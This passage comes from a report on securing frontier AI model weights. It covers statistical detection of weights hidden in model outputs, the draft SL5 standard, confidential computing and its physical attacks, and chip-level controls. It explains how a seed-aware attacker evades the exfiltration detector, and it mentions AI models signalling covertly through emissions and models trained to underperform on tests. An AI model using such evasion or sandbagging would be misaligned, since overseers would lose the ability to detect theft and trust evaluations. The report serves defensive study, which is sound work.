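The guarantee holds only if the checking server and the log can be trusted, the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check, and the attacker has no other channel, such as the timing of messages. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer must then protect.

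### Catching patient thieves

A rule that judges one token at a time can miss an attacker who never does anything very suspicious. Adding up the evidence over months creates a different problem, because honest noise will eventually set off almost any alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, deal with both problems by treating the evidence like a gambler's winnings. It starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

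new evidence = old evidence × [1 + λ × (A − q)]

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet, which the detector fixes before the answer arrives. If the server is honest, the bets on average lose money or break even. The chance of ever turning 1 into 200 with such bets is at most 1 in 200, so the alarm goes off at 200. With another 0.5% for the chance that q is too low, the total false-alarm risk is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. The full method averages seven such bets, each with a different definition of "suspicious".

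The 1% holds only while the traffic resembles the honest traffic used to estimate q. New kinds of prompts or new server software may require measuring q again.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models, using 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 answers for each attack. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the alarm went off in every sequence, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It never went off for an honest server. An attacker who knew the seed could restrict the hidden data to near-ties, where it looks most like noise. The table shows how often the alarm detected this stronger attack at three leakage rates, in bits per token.

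| Model | Slow leak (0.007–0.010) | Medium leak (0.017–0.026) | Faster leak (0.030–0.047) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Their honest answers contained more large mismatches, which made it easier for the attacker to hide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. The result is still a concern because developers use this design for many of their largest models.

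If the detector misses leaks of 0.03 bits per token, a service producing a million tokens per second would take more than eight years to leak a terabyte, even if the attacker controlled every answer. Sevenfold compression would reduce that to about 14 months, by which time open-weight models would probably have caught up. A small secret such as a 256-bit encryption key, however, would need only about 8,500 tokens.

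Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also built an alarm from Rinberg and colleagues' rule for single tokens. It missed every attack by someone without the seed and raised false alarms on at least 98% of honest sequences. This result favours pooling evidence, but it doesn't undermine Rinberg and colleagues' proof, because they had left operators to decide when to raise an alarm.

Anthropic, which employs a co-author of both papers, has begun to use the idea. By October 2026 it had a prototype that checks whether answers in its live service come from a particular set of weights. It also signs all its internal token traffic, which has so far revealed one rare, harmless glitch. Anthropic was originally worried that someone might secretly alter a model after training. It has not published detection rates for hidden data.

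### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, has also tried to cover the other ways weights could leave a data centre. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds requirements to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. Version 0.1 was published in March 2026, with input from a technical group that has grown to about 100 people. This first draft deals mainly with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because a developer couldn't add them quickly.

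The draft is written for a laboratory that is close to automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more for internal work than for sale to customers. It therefore requires a network with no outside connection. Such a network cannot host a public service, so the problem of fitting a busy one under a low egress limit does not arise. A developer could keep an unreleased model on this network, but to sell access it would need another copy elsewhere, with weaker protection.

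**Weight enclaves** are smaller, stricter areas inside the isolated network. They hold the weights and the machines that use them for training, inference or studying the model's internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only tested, cryptographically signed code. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send requests to the model, but hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, even if an intruder has taken over the software undetected.

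Thiergart and colleagues haven't chosen a number for the cap, which would depend on the size of the model. To stay under it, a developer could remove the model's reasoning before sending an answer, or send only a plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out. The approach works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

**Buildings** follow the rules for rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, people enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Computers give off faint radio signals from which a well-equipped spy can reconstruct data, so the racks in weight enclaves must weaken those signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power. The shielding is also meant to stop an AI model from communicating by deliberately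 varying the signals.

**Staff** fall into five levels according to what they can access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels also have interviews. Only those at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people, including at least one from that level. The rules also include limits on second jobs and a duty to report foreign contacts from the third level up.

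**Supplies** need checking because an attacker could tamper with a chip before it arrives. The draft calls for inspections for counterfeit parts, including X-rays, and tests on a sample of AI chips before the developer accepts a delivery. The chips must be able to encrypt the weights so that the computers hosting the chips cannot read them. The developer also keeps incoming data in a separate area until it has screened the data for material that could corrupt a model during training or manipulate it afterwards.

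### The cost in research speed

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much these measures would slow research, but some of the delay is easy to see. A researcher can't write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, so even a one-line change has to go through testing and signing first. If that took two hours, someone used to trying twenty small changes a day would manage about four. The delay would particularly hurt research on a model's internal workings, which needs direct access to the weights and a lot of trial and error.

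Other work would suffer less. The wider network allows code that nobody has fully reviewed, as long as it runs in a confined environment, so AI models could still write and run many experiments there. But everyone would lose direct internet access and have to work in shielded offices without phones or video calls.

A cap on how fast data can leave a data centre may make it impossible to train a single model across several sites. Each group of chips calculates how every weight should change, and the groups must combine their results before continuing. For a 1-terabyte model, the results are also about a terabyte. Two sites that combined them every ten seconds would need a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second, and a thief could use it to take the whole model in ten seconds. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, a single exchange would take 11.6 days.

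The draft bans direct network links between enclaves and requires any transfer too big for the cap to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, training in which the sites exchange results once a day by courier. The ten-second schedule has 8,640 exchanges a day, so the training method would have to change a great deal. A developer could avoid the problem by putting all the chips for a training run in one place, if the site had enough electricity.

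### Open questions and the 2028/2029 target

The draft leaves open whether sites could ever exchange this much data safely over a network. It requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. But Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even several devices in a row would stop the most capable states.

They also doubt that companies can vet their own staff well enough. A private employer can't investigate people the way a government can, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor them. Government involvement may be the answer, perhaps through classified contracts or new legal powers. Screening of incoming data is even weaker, since no known method reliably catches material planted by a sophisticated attacker.

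The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives outsiders meaningful assurance. They also don't know whether chips with the necessary security features will be available in time.

The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. That may be too late for the situation the draft is meant to address, because Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, developers will have to depend on measures that need no new buildings or chips, such as egress limits, two-person approval and output checks.

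## Can weights run on someone else's machine and stay secret?

A developer that sells access to a model usually keeps copies of the weights outside its most secure rooms, often on a cloud company's machines. Confidential computing is meant to keep those copies secret from whoever owns the machines. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. TEEs protect well against software attacks, and on Nvidia's Blackwell chips they can slow a model by as little as 1–3%. They don't reliably stop someone who can open the server, and since 2025 researchers have broken them with equipment costing less than $1,000.

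### How the key reaches the processor

Encryption protects a file in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Anyone who controls an ordinary computer can then copy them from its memory. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the computer calculate directly on encrypted numbers. However, *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this often multiplies the computation by 1,000 to 100,000, which is far too much for a large model. A practical system therefore has to decrypt the weights, and the aim is to control where this happens.

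Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for doing this. (Pattern Labs has since renamed itself Irregular.) The main steps are:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file wherever it is convenient, such as ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The developer prepares a program that can load and run a model, and records its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program's contents. The program contains no secrets, so anyone involved can inspect it.
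3. The host machine starts the program inside a TEE. The hardware calculates its own fingerprints of the program and the software beneath it.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, a public one for locking messages and a private one for unlocking them. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the public key. This is attestation.
5. The key service checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the fingerprints match an approved version. It then locks the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
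6. The program unlocks the weights' key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

Someone who copies the encrypted file or intercepts the key in transit can't read either. If the machine's owner changes a single line of the program to save a copy of the weights, the program's fingerprint changes and the key service won't release the key.

The key service is an obvious target because compromising it can defeat all of these protections. If the developer runs it in the same cloud account that stores the encrypted weights, an intruder who takes over the administrator's login can change the release rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. The developer could run the service on its own machine instead, but would then have to build it securely and connect it to the cloud. The strictest option is to run it inside a TEE as well, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic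 say RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when someone needs to load the weights.

The program needs as much care as the key service. If someone finds a flaw in it, the developer has to remove the flawed version from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker could run that version and exploit the flaw. Whoever builds the program could also add code that leaks the weights. One way to detect this is for several parties to build the program separately from the same source code and check that they get identical files.

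### Two ways to attach an AI chip

Large models run mainly on accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations, rather than on a server's main processor. The protection has to cover both.

One way is to use an accelerator with its own TEE. The accelerator decrypts the weights, keeps them in its private memory, and switches off the debugging tools that could reveal them. The developer can send encrypted weights through an untrusted main processor to the accelerator. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor can decrypt the weights first and re-encrypt them for the accelerator. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's TEE, so the secrecy of the weights depends on Intel's or AMD's technology as well as Nvidia's.

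The other way is to connect an accelerator that has no TEE to a TEE on the main processor. Hardware rules can block all other programs from using the accelerator, or the system can protect an entire virtual machine, including the accelerator. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. This approach works with more kinds of chip, but the weights travel from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier attack that reconstructed a neural network exactly by reading the traffic on this connection. Protecting an entire virtual machine also puts its operating system inside the protected area, which gives attackers more code to search for flaws.

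### What the protection costs in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, using one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four chips and about 3% slower on eight. Training was 10–13% slower because the chips exchange much more data and have to encrypt all of it.

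The delay came from communication, including about 12 extra microseconds for every command the main processor sent to an accelerator. The calculations took no longer. In a simplified test, one step of text generation needed about 181 commands, and the protection made that step take 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands, the same step took only 4% longer. Standard software without this adjustment lost 30–40% of its speed, so a developer that simply turns the protection on may get a much worse result than the headline figure.

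The two researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers think the technology is fast, though they say Nvidia has reported similar results. A bigger limitation is that they tested only one server. Its eight chips together have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, slightly less than the 1.56 terabytes needed just to store Kimi K3's published files. The largest models therefore need several servers, and the study didn't measure how much protecting the traffic between servers slows them down.

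### Between a download and a hosted service

Confidential computing could allow a third kind of distribution, in which the customer has the hardware and the encrypted weights but can't read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this as one of its uses. A hospital, for example, could use a closed model with the privacy of an open-weight one. If the protection held, the hospital couldn't copy the weights or fine-tune them to remove refusals. The developer could also include its safety filters in the approved program, so that removing them would change the program's fingerprint.

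The developer would know less about how people used the model than it does with a hosted service. It could have the program report suspicious requests, but more reporting would mean less privacy for the customer. Stopping a misbehaving customer would also be harder. The key service could refuse to release the key again, but a program that had already loaded the weights could keep running until someone restarted it, unless the developer had built in an expiry date. A customer with its own servers could also ask the model millions of questions and use the answers to distil it without the developer noticing.

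Customers would give up some of the independence that open weights provide. If the developer went bankrupt, or its government blocked exports of the model, the key service could close, and the model would then stop working at its next restart. Customers also couldn't inspect or alter the model freely. So this arrangement meets the demand for privacy much better than the demand for control.

### Encrypted files, locked models and OML

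Other methods are meant to protect distributed weights without running the whole model in a TEE. They guard against different people, and none is a full substitute for a TEE.

**CryptoTensors** (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is an encrypted version of Safetensors, a common file format for publishing weights. It encrypts each block of weights with its own key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The file also contains the rules for releasing the master key, which can include an attestation check. The format can encrypt only some of the blocks, so a company that fine-tuned an open-weight model could protect just the parts it changed.

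In tests on six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, encrypted files took between two and twenty times as long to load. The largest model took 112 seconds instead of 8 in one widely used program. Once loaded, the models ran at almost their normal speed. Zhu and colleagues measured speed and compatibility but did not test resistance to attack, and they assume that the key service is secure. The format protects the weights from someone who finds or steals the file. Its main weakness is that the computer keeps the decrypted weights in ordinary memory, where a customer with permission to run the model could copy them unless it had to run the model in a TEE.

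**Model locking** leaves the weights readable but makes them useless without a key stored in the accelerator. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this by scrambling the order of certain numbers. Suppose one step of a model should multiply 3 by 2 and 5 by 10, then add the results to get 56. If the weights 2 and 10 are swapped, the answer is 40. The chip uses the key to rearrange the numbers so that they match again. LLA targets the few hundred to few thousand places where a mistake does the most damage, all in one layer near the start of the model.

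The lock used a 7,168-bit key and added less than 0.1% to the computation, and a wrong key made the models unusable. Li and colleagues then tried to recover the keys of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by comparing the locked model's answers with those of a working copy. Their best attacks corrected up to 86% of the scrambled positions when the key was short, but no more than 38% when it was longest.

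These results are encouraging, but each attack ran for at most two hours on a workstation with one graphics card. A state agency could use far more time and computing power. The tests also simulated the lock in software, and a real one would require manufacturers to add a new part to their chips. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a well-resourced attacker might use distillation to train a replacement for the locked layer instead of finding the key. Since the rest of the model is readable, this would probably cost far less than training a whole model.

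**OML** stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". Cheng and colleagues want a model that anyone can download and run but that works properly only when its owner has approved each request. The user would send the owner a coded summary that doesn't reveal the request, and receive a permission token valid only for that request.

Users could delete an ordinary check for the token from the program, so the check has to be part of the calculation, where removing it ruins the model. Cheng and colleagues compare several ways to do this. Disguising the code takes little computing power but has no proven security, homomorphic encryption is secure but too slow, and a TEE is a compromise that requires trust in the hardware. In 2024 they thought large models couldn't use TEEs because suitable accelerators weren't commercially available, but they are now. They also prove that no method can be perfect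 against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved requests, because the model's answers gradually reveal what it does. Distillation poses the same problem for hosted models.

OML 1.0, the version actually built, detects unreported use of a model but doesn't block it. The model is trained to give secret answers to secret questions, so its owner can recognise it. Companies that offer the model to the public agree to report every use and pay a deposit. Inspectors then pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the model gives the secret answer but the company hasn't reported the request, the company loses its deposit. Each question raises the chance of catching a company that doesn't report every use.

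Cheng and colleagues could add around 1,000 secret questions to a model with about 7 billion parameters with little loss of accuracy, and about half or more still worked after ordinary fine-tuning. A company that hid 5% of its requests would have a 99.4% chance of being caught after 100 questions. The method may help a business collect licence fees, but like other tests of a model's origin, it doesn't help against someone who runs the model privately.

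| Method | What it protects | Cost in speed | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested key release | Weights in use, mainly against attacks through software | 1–3% for inference, 10–13% for training, if well configured | Speed on one server; other teams broke the attestation physically |
| CryptoTensors | The stored file, against people without the key | Loading takes 2–20 times as long; almost no cost afterwards | Speed on six models, without attacks |
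| LLA model lock | The working model, against people without the right chip | Less than 0.1% more computation | Attempts to recover the key on four small models |
| OML 1.0 | Licence terms, through detection after the event | Almost none | Accuracy and survival of secret answers on a model of about 7 billion parameters |

### Physical attacks since 2025

Three attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs), all developed at universities, became public in autumn 2025. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail each place a small device between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. The memory is encrypted, but the same data at the same location always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker who sees enough repeats can work out some of the secrets.

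Manufacturers accepted this weakness to support more memory. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel's earlier design for personal computers encrypted memory more safely but supported only 512 megabytes. The server version supports up to a terabyte, which is much more useful for AI.

The attacks are cheap. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, puts the cost of their device at less than €50. Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on TEE.fail, using second-hand equipment and basic soldering tools. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The security writer Bruce Schneier describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system's kernel (*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). Preparing the attack takes more skill than those figures suggest, but it is well within the means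 of a criminal gang.

SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory and affects the latest TEEs from both Intel and AMD, whereas WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type. Nvidia's protection depends on these TEEs, so it was affected too.

Most seriously, Chuang and colleagues stole a key that an Intel processor uses to prove that it is genuine, which let them sign false attestations for a machine with no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own and ran AI software outside any TEE while appearing to follow the rules. They didn't try to steal a frontier model, but a key service that accepted a false attestation would send the attacker the key to decrypt the entire weights file.

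Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop physical attacks like WireTap and Battering RAM, so it didn't plan to register them as official vulnerabilities. Some newer Intel processors have an optional setting that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel told the researchers that it couldn't use an update to fix the weakness TEE.fail exploits in existing processors. AMD also doesn't promise that its product will stop physical attacks.

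This position is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked doors are supposed to keep attackers away from the servers. A TEE there is a useful extra defence against remote intruders and dishonest administrators, though a technician who can open the machines remains a danger. The position is much less reasonable when the weights are on a customer's own hardware, because a dishonest customer already has the physical access and control of the operating system that TEE.fail needs.

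Services that issue keys can be stricter about which machines they trust. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a processor is in a secure location, or approving individual processors in advance. This would stop someone from breaking a TEE at home and using it to request keys meant for a data centre, but it wouldn't stop a customer from attacking its own approved machine.

Jain and colleagues point out that Nvidia's accelerators control access to the weights in their memory but don't encrypt them there, so a physical attack on the chip might read them directly. Asad and Grunseid describe weights in accelerator memory as encrypted too, but they measured encryption only on connections between chips.

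CloakLM, software by Jain and colleagues, shuffles a model's weights around in memory so that they are hard to reassemble from a stolen snapshot. Llama and Qwen models ran with it at close to normal speed. Jain and colleagues present it as a way to make theft harder, not impossible, and it doesn't work against someone who controls the operating system. It could therefore help a developer that rents accelerators from a cloud company, but not one that sends weights to an untrustworthy customer.

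Outsiders also have difficulty judging how many flaws remain. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a study of Nvidia's system, found that some components are hidden inside the chips and others come only as finished programs without readable source code. Data also moves between processor and accelerator by several routes, each of which someone has to check. Customers therefore have to take much of Nvidia's protection on trust, though none of this shows that it is weak.

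### A secure module for weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a more specialised device, the secure weight module, in their July 2026 agenda for AI security. It is tamper-resistant hardware designed to protect weights from theft or misuse. The experts they consulted ranked it eighth among the field's most important needs and ranked wider use of confidential computing fourth. The higher ranking makes sense because developers can already buy confidential computing, while the module still has to be designed and built.

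Banks have long used tamper-resistant devices to protect encryption keys, and some erase the keys if anyone opens the case. Protecting weights this way is much harder. An encryption key may take up only 32 bytes, while a frontier model takes up a terabyte or more. A bank's device can also use its key internally and send out only the result. A module that only stored weights would expose them when it passed them to an ordinary accelerator, so it would have to contain the accelerator too.

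The published attacks suggest that memory encryption should produce different ciphertext each time, even for identical data, and should detect any attempt to change or replay that ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for large amounts of memory needs more research. Speed is a particular problem because an accelerator reads weights from its memory at every step of text generation. Jain and colleagues think encrypting accelerator memory would be too slow. A solution would also have to protect the links between modules, since a frontier model may need dozens of chips.

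Even a perfect module would have to let answers out. It could prevent someone from copying the file, but people could still use the answers to distill the model, and compromised software inside the module could hide data in them. Designers also have to decide how easily the module should destroy its keys. A module that is too sensitive could shut down a hospital's model after a power fault, while one that isn't sensitive enough may let an attacker in before it destroys the keys.

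### Would weights go the way of DVDs?

Film companies encrypted DVDs and built the keys into every player. In 1999, programmers released software that could unlock the discs, so anyone could copy a film without breaking the protection themselves. Sceptics expect the same to happen with weights, because if one person defeats a TEE and posts the decrypted file, nobody else needs to.

Games consoles block unauthorised games, so a pirated copy is often useless without a modified console or software that imitates one. Weights are more like films, because once decrypted they run on any sufficiently powerful computer. LLA's lock ties the model to a special chip, much as a game is tied to its console, but anyone who learned the key could put the numbers back in order and publish a version that worked on ordinary chips.

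Protection will probably work better for weights than it did for films, for three reasons. A film has to appear on a screen, where a camera can record it, but a model's user never needs to see its weights. (Distillation is roughly like filming the screen, but it gives an imperfect copy and takes much more work.) DVD players also had their keys built in, while a key service can check each machine and refuse suspicious ones. Finally, a popular film can sell for decades, while a model may lose its lead over open-weight models in three to seven months, so half a year of protection may be enough.

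But a frontier model is worth far more to a thief than any film. Teenagers and hobbyists broke many copy-protection systems, and model weights would also attract intelligence agencies.

The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many sites hold the weights. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of losing its copy while the model is still ahead of open ones. With five sites, the chance that at least one copy escapes is about 5%. With 100 sites, it is 63%. These figures assume that sites fail independently, which is optimistic if they all use the same chips, because a method that works on one may work on all of them. Until hardware can withstand attacks by its owner, sending encrypted frontier weights to a few well-guarded data centres is defensible, but sending them to every customer who wants a private copy is not.

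## Could chips enforce rules on the models they run?

Sending encrypted weights to customers is risky because today's hardware can't reliably resist tampering by its owner. A chip that enforced rules on its owner would have the same problem. Researchers have still designed chips that would run a workload only if it met certain conditions, and simpler features, such as a check on which country a chip is in, already exist. These controls could substantially limit the training of new frontier models, but they could do much less about a model that someone has already downloaded.

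### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes adding two things to each AI chip.

The first is a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose processor that sits between the AI chip and everything connected to it. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt them, sign statements about them, and block them. Suppose a developer has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Each chip's guarantee processor counts the operations the chip performs and signs the count. The processors can then combine their counts and issue one signed statement that the total is below the limit, without revealing the exact total or anything else about the model. They can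 also be set to enforce the promise by stopping the training run when it reaches the limit.

The second is a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If anyone tries to open it, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs the statements. The circuit can also blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, which permanently disables the chip.

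Such a drastic response isn't always necessary. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that checking past use requires only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, because inspectors would notice if someone had opened many of them. A promise about future use requires more than evidence of tampering, because the owner could keep the promise until it became inconvenient, then break open the enclosures and use the chips without restriction.

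The rules are software, so they can change. Each guarantee processor might have to install an update every three months or block its chip from operating. Updates could require approval from the chip's owner alone or from a group of governments by vote.

### Location checks, licences and limits on linking chips

A **location check** doesn't need a new chip. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

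maximum distance in km ≈ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the server gets a reply after one millisecond, the chip is within about 100 kilometres. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the owner can't make a distant chip look close by delaying the signal. But the owner could steal the chip's secret key and have another device near the server answer in its place. The TEE.fail attack obtained such a key from an Intel processor.

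Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia would pass the check.

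**Offline licensing** makes a chip stop working unless its owner keeps renewing its licence. The licence is a small file, signed by a regulator or manufacturer, that names the chip and states how long it may run. The chip checks the signature, counts down the time, and stops when the licence expires. The owner can deliver the next licence on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need a constant internet connection. If licences last 90 days and smugglers take chips at random times, a smuggled chip will work for another 45 days on average.

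Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to add a licence check to existing chips by changing their firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. Many chips accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, so the manufacturer would have to cooperate. A firmware check would also be weaker than a purpose-built design, because on chips without special protection, an attacker can make the signature check accept unauthorised firmware by disturbing the voltage at exactly the right moment.

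**Limits on linking chips** restrict how many can work together on one task. The FlexHEG study lists a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale uses, which would let small users avoid more intrusive checks. A limit of 100 chips would hinder a large training run but would not stop anyone from running Kimi K3, whose published files would fit in the memory of nine Nvidia B200 chips. A limit low enough to block Kimi K3 would also block many ordinary business uses. The rule would also have to restrict slower connections, or a developer could train on many small clusters and combine their results over an ordinary network.

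None of these simpler controls detects which model a chip is running. They can affect the spread of open-weight models only indirectly, by making chips harder to obtain or use in large numbers.

### A rule that chips run only approved models

An August 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip that runs most large models) load only models that have a safety certificate. The post compares these certificates to the ones websites use to show that they encrypt visitors' data. It suggests putting the check in CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source software for running programs on its GPUs, because new GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA.

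The chip would need a way to recognise an approved model. The simplest is to calculate a fingerprint from the model's weights, as attestation does from a program, and compare it with a signed fingerprint of the approved model. This identifies an exact copy, but it doesn't show how large or dangerous a change is.

Signature checks could still work when a model is split across several chips. The signer could divide the file into one-megabyte blocks and sign a list of their fingerprints, so that each chip could check the blocks it received. Kimi K3 would need about 1.56 million fingerprints. At 32 bytes each, the list would take up 50 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the model's size.

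Compression causes more trouble because rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits changes almost every block, so each compressed version needs its own certificate. A developer could sign the versions it publishes, but volunteers make others for home computers, and someone would have to check that those were only compressed copies.

Fine-tuning is harder still, as the post recognises. If chips ran only the original weights, researchers and hobbyists could no longer run their harmless modified versions. Allowing small changes could let through harmful versions too, because a small change can be enough to remove a model's refusals. Someone would have to test how each new version behaves. FlexHEG chips could run a standard test and sign the result without revealing the weights. But a developer may have trained the model to do badly on the test, and the FlexHEG study calls making tests reliable in that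 case a very difficult open problem.

The owner could also disguise a model. A chip processes weights as arrays of numbers, like the data in a weather forecast. If the rule blocked only a list of known dangerous models, the owner could rearrange a model's weights without changing its behaviour, and its fingerprint would no longer match the one on the list. Blocking everything that isn't on an approved list would prevent this, but the list would have to include every weather forecast, because if forecasts were exempt, the owner could present the model as one.

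### Who signs, and what happens to private models?

If developers sign their own models, Z.ai can certify GLM-5.3, and the certificate will show only that nobody has altered it. Epoch AI used the unaltered model in its attacks on Firefox, so a certificate wouldn't have prevented them. Checking that a model is the original therefore helps only if the original has working safeguards.

An independent body or government could insist on better safeguards before signing a model. But the post admits that nobody knows how to establish conclusively that a model is safe. Its comparison with website certificates is therefore rather weak, because a certificate confirms something fairly easy to check, and even a fraudulent website can have one. A government that signed models would also control which foreign models its citizens, and everyone else who bought the chips, could use.

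A hospital that has trained a model on its own patients' X-rays, for example, could register the model's fingerprint and keep the weights private, but the signer would then know nothing about what the model does. Testing the model inside a TEE could protect the hospital's secrets, though it would mean extra work every time the hospital updated the model.

The post suggests limiting the rule to models judged dangerously powerful, such as those that reach Anthropic's ASL-3 level, which would spare most such users. But a chip can't measure a model's hacking ability from its weights. Size could serve as a rough guide, though small models keep improving and an owner might disguise one large model as several small ones.

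One reply to the post recommends building the check into the chip's hardware, as Apple does to keep unapproved software off its devices. Some Nvidia GPUs already have attestation hardware that could serve as a starting point. The reply also relays a specialist's warning that Nvidia's version has probably had little testing, so experts who tried might well find a flaw. Apple's protection is years older and has held up well. But Apple's check covers only programs, so an approved iPhone app can still load an open-weight model that its user has downloaded.

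The post's author has built a proof of concept using AMD's TEE, since outsiders can't modify CUDA. The author considers the technical work a smaller obstacle than commercial incentives and getting the industry to agree. That may be true of building a check that recognises approved files, but deciding which files to approve still looks harder.

### Training a model and running a downloaded one

The case for chip rules is much stronger for controlling large-scale training. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 1,300 chips for three months. Developers usually want the newest chips for this, and the chips have to exchange data constantly. A guarantee processor on each chip would have many chances to count operations or require a licence.

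Removing a model's safeguards takes far less. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Fine-tuning GLM-5.3, which has about 750 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a two-millionth of 10²⁵. The rule of thumb behind this estimate probably overstates the work for models that use only part of their network for each token. A compute threshold low enough to cover this job would also cover almost every ordinary use of a data-centre chip.

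The table assumes Nvidia B200 chips except in the last row. The figures for running a model count only the memory needed to store its weights, so real systems would need somewhat more.

| Activity | Hardware needed | Chip rules that could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Training with 10²⁵ operations | About 1,300 chips for three months | Compute limits, licences, cluster limits |
| Running Kimi K3 | At least 9 chips | Licences; an approved-model rule |
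| Running GLM-5.3 at 4 bits | At least 3 chips | Licences; an approved-model rule |
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals | A few chips, probably for under an hour | Licences; an approved-model rule that also covers training |
| Running Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits | One top gaming card | None, unless the rules cover gaming cards |

Four rows of the table mention licences, but a company with a valid licence could still run whatever it liked. The approved-model rule is the only control that distinguishes between uses of a downloaded model, and it is the least developed.

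Even a perfect rule would apply only to chips built to enforce it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build FlexHEG into all leading designs. Using data from Epoch AI, they expect older chips to remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. That adds up to 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034.

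That estimate is about frontier development. A chip too slow to train the next frontier model can still run a downloaded one, so old chips would remain a gap in an approved-model rule for longer. A criminal who used an old machine to remove a model's safeguards could run the altered copy on that machine, even though a controlled chip would block it.

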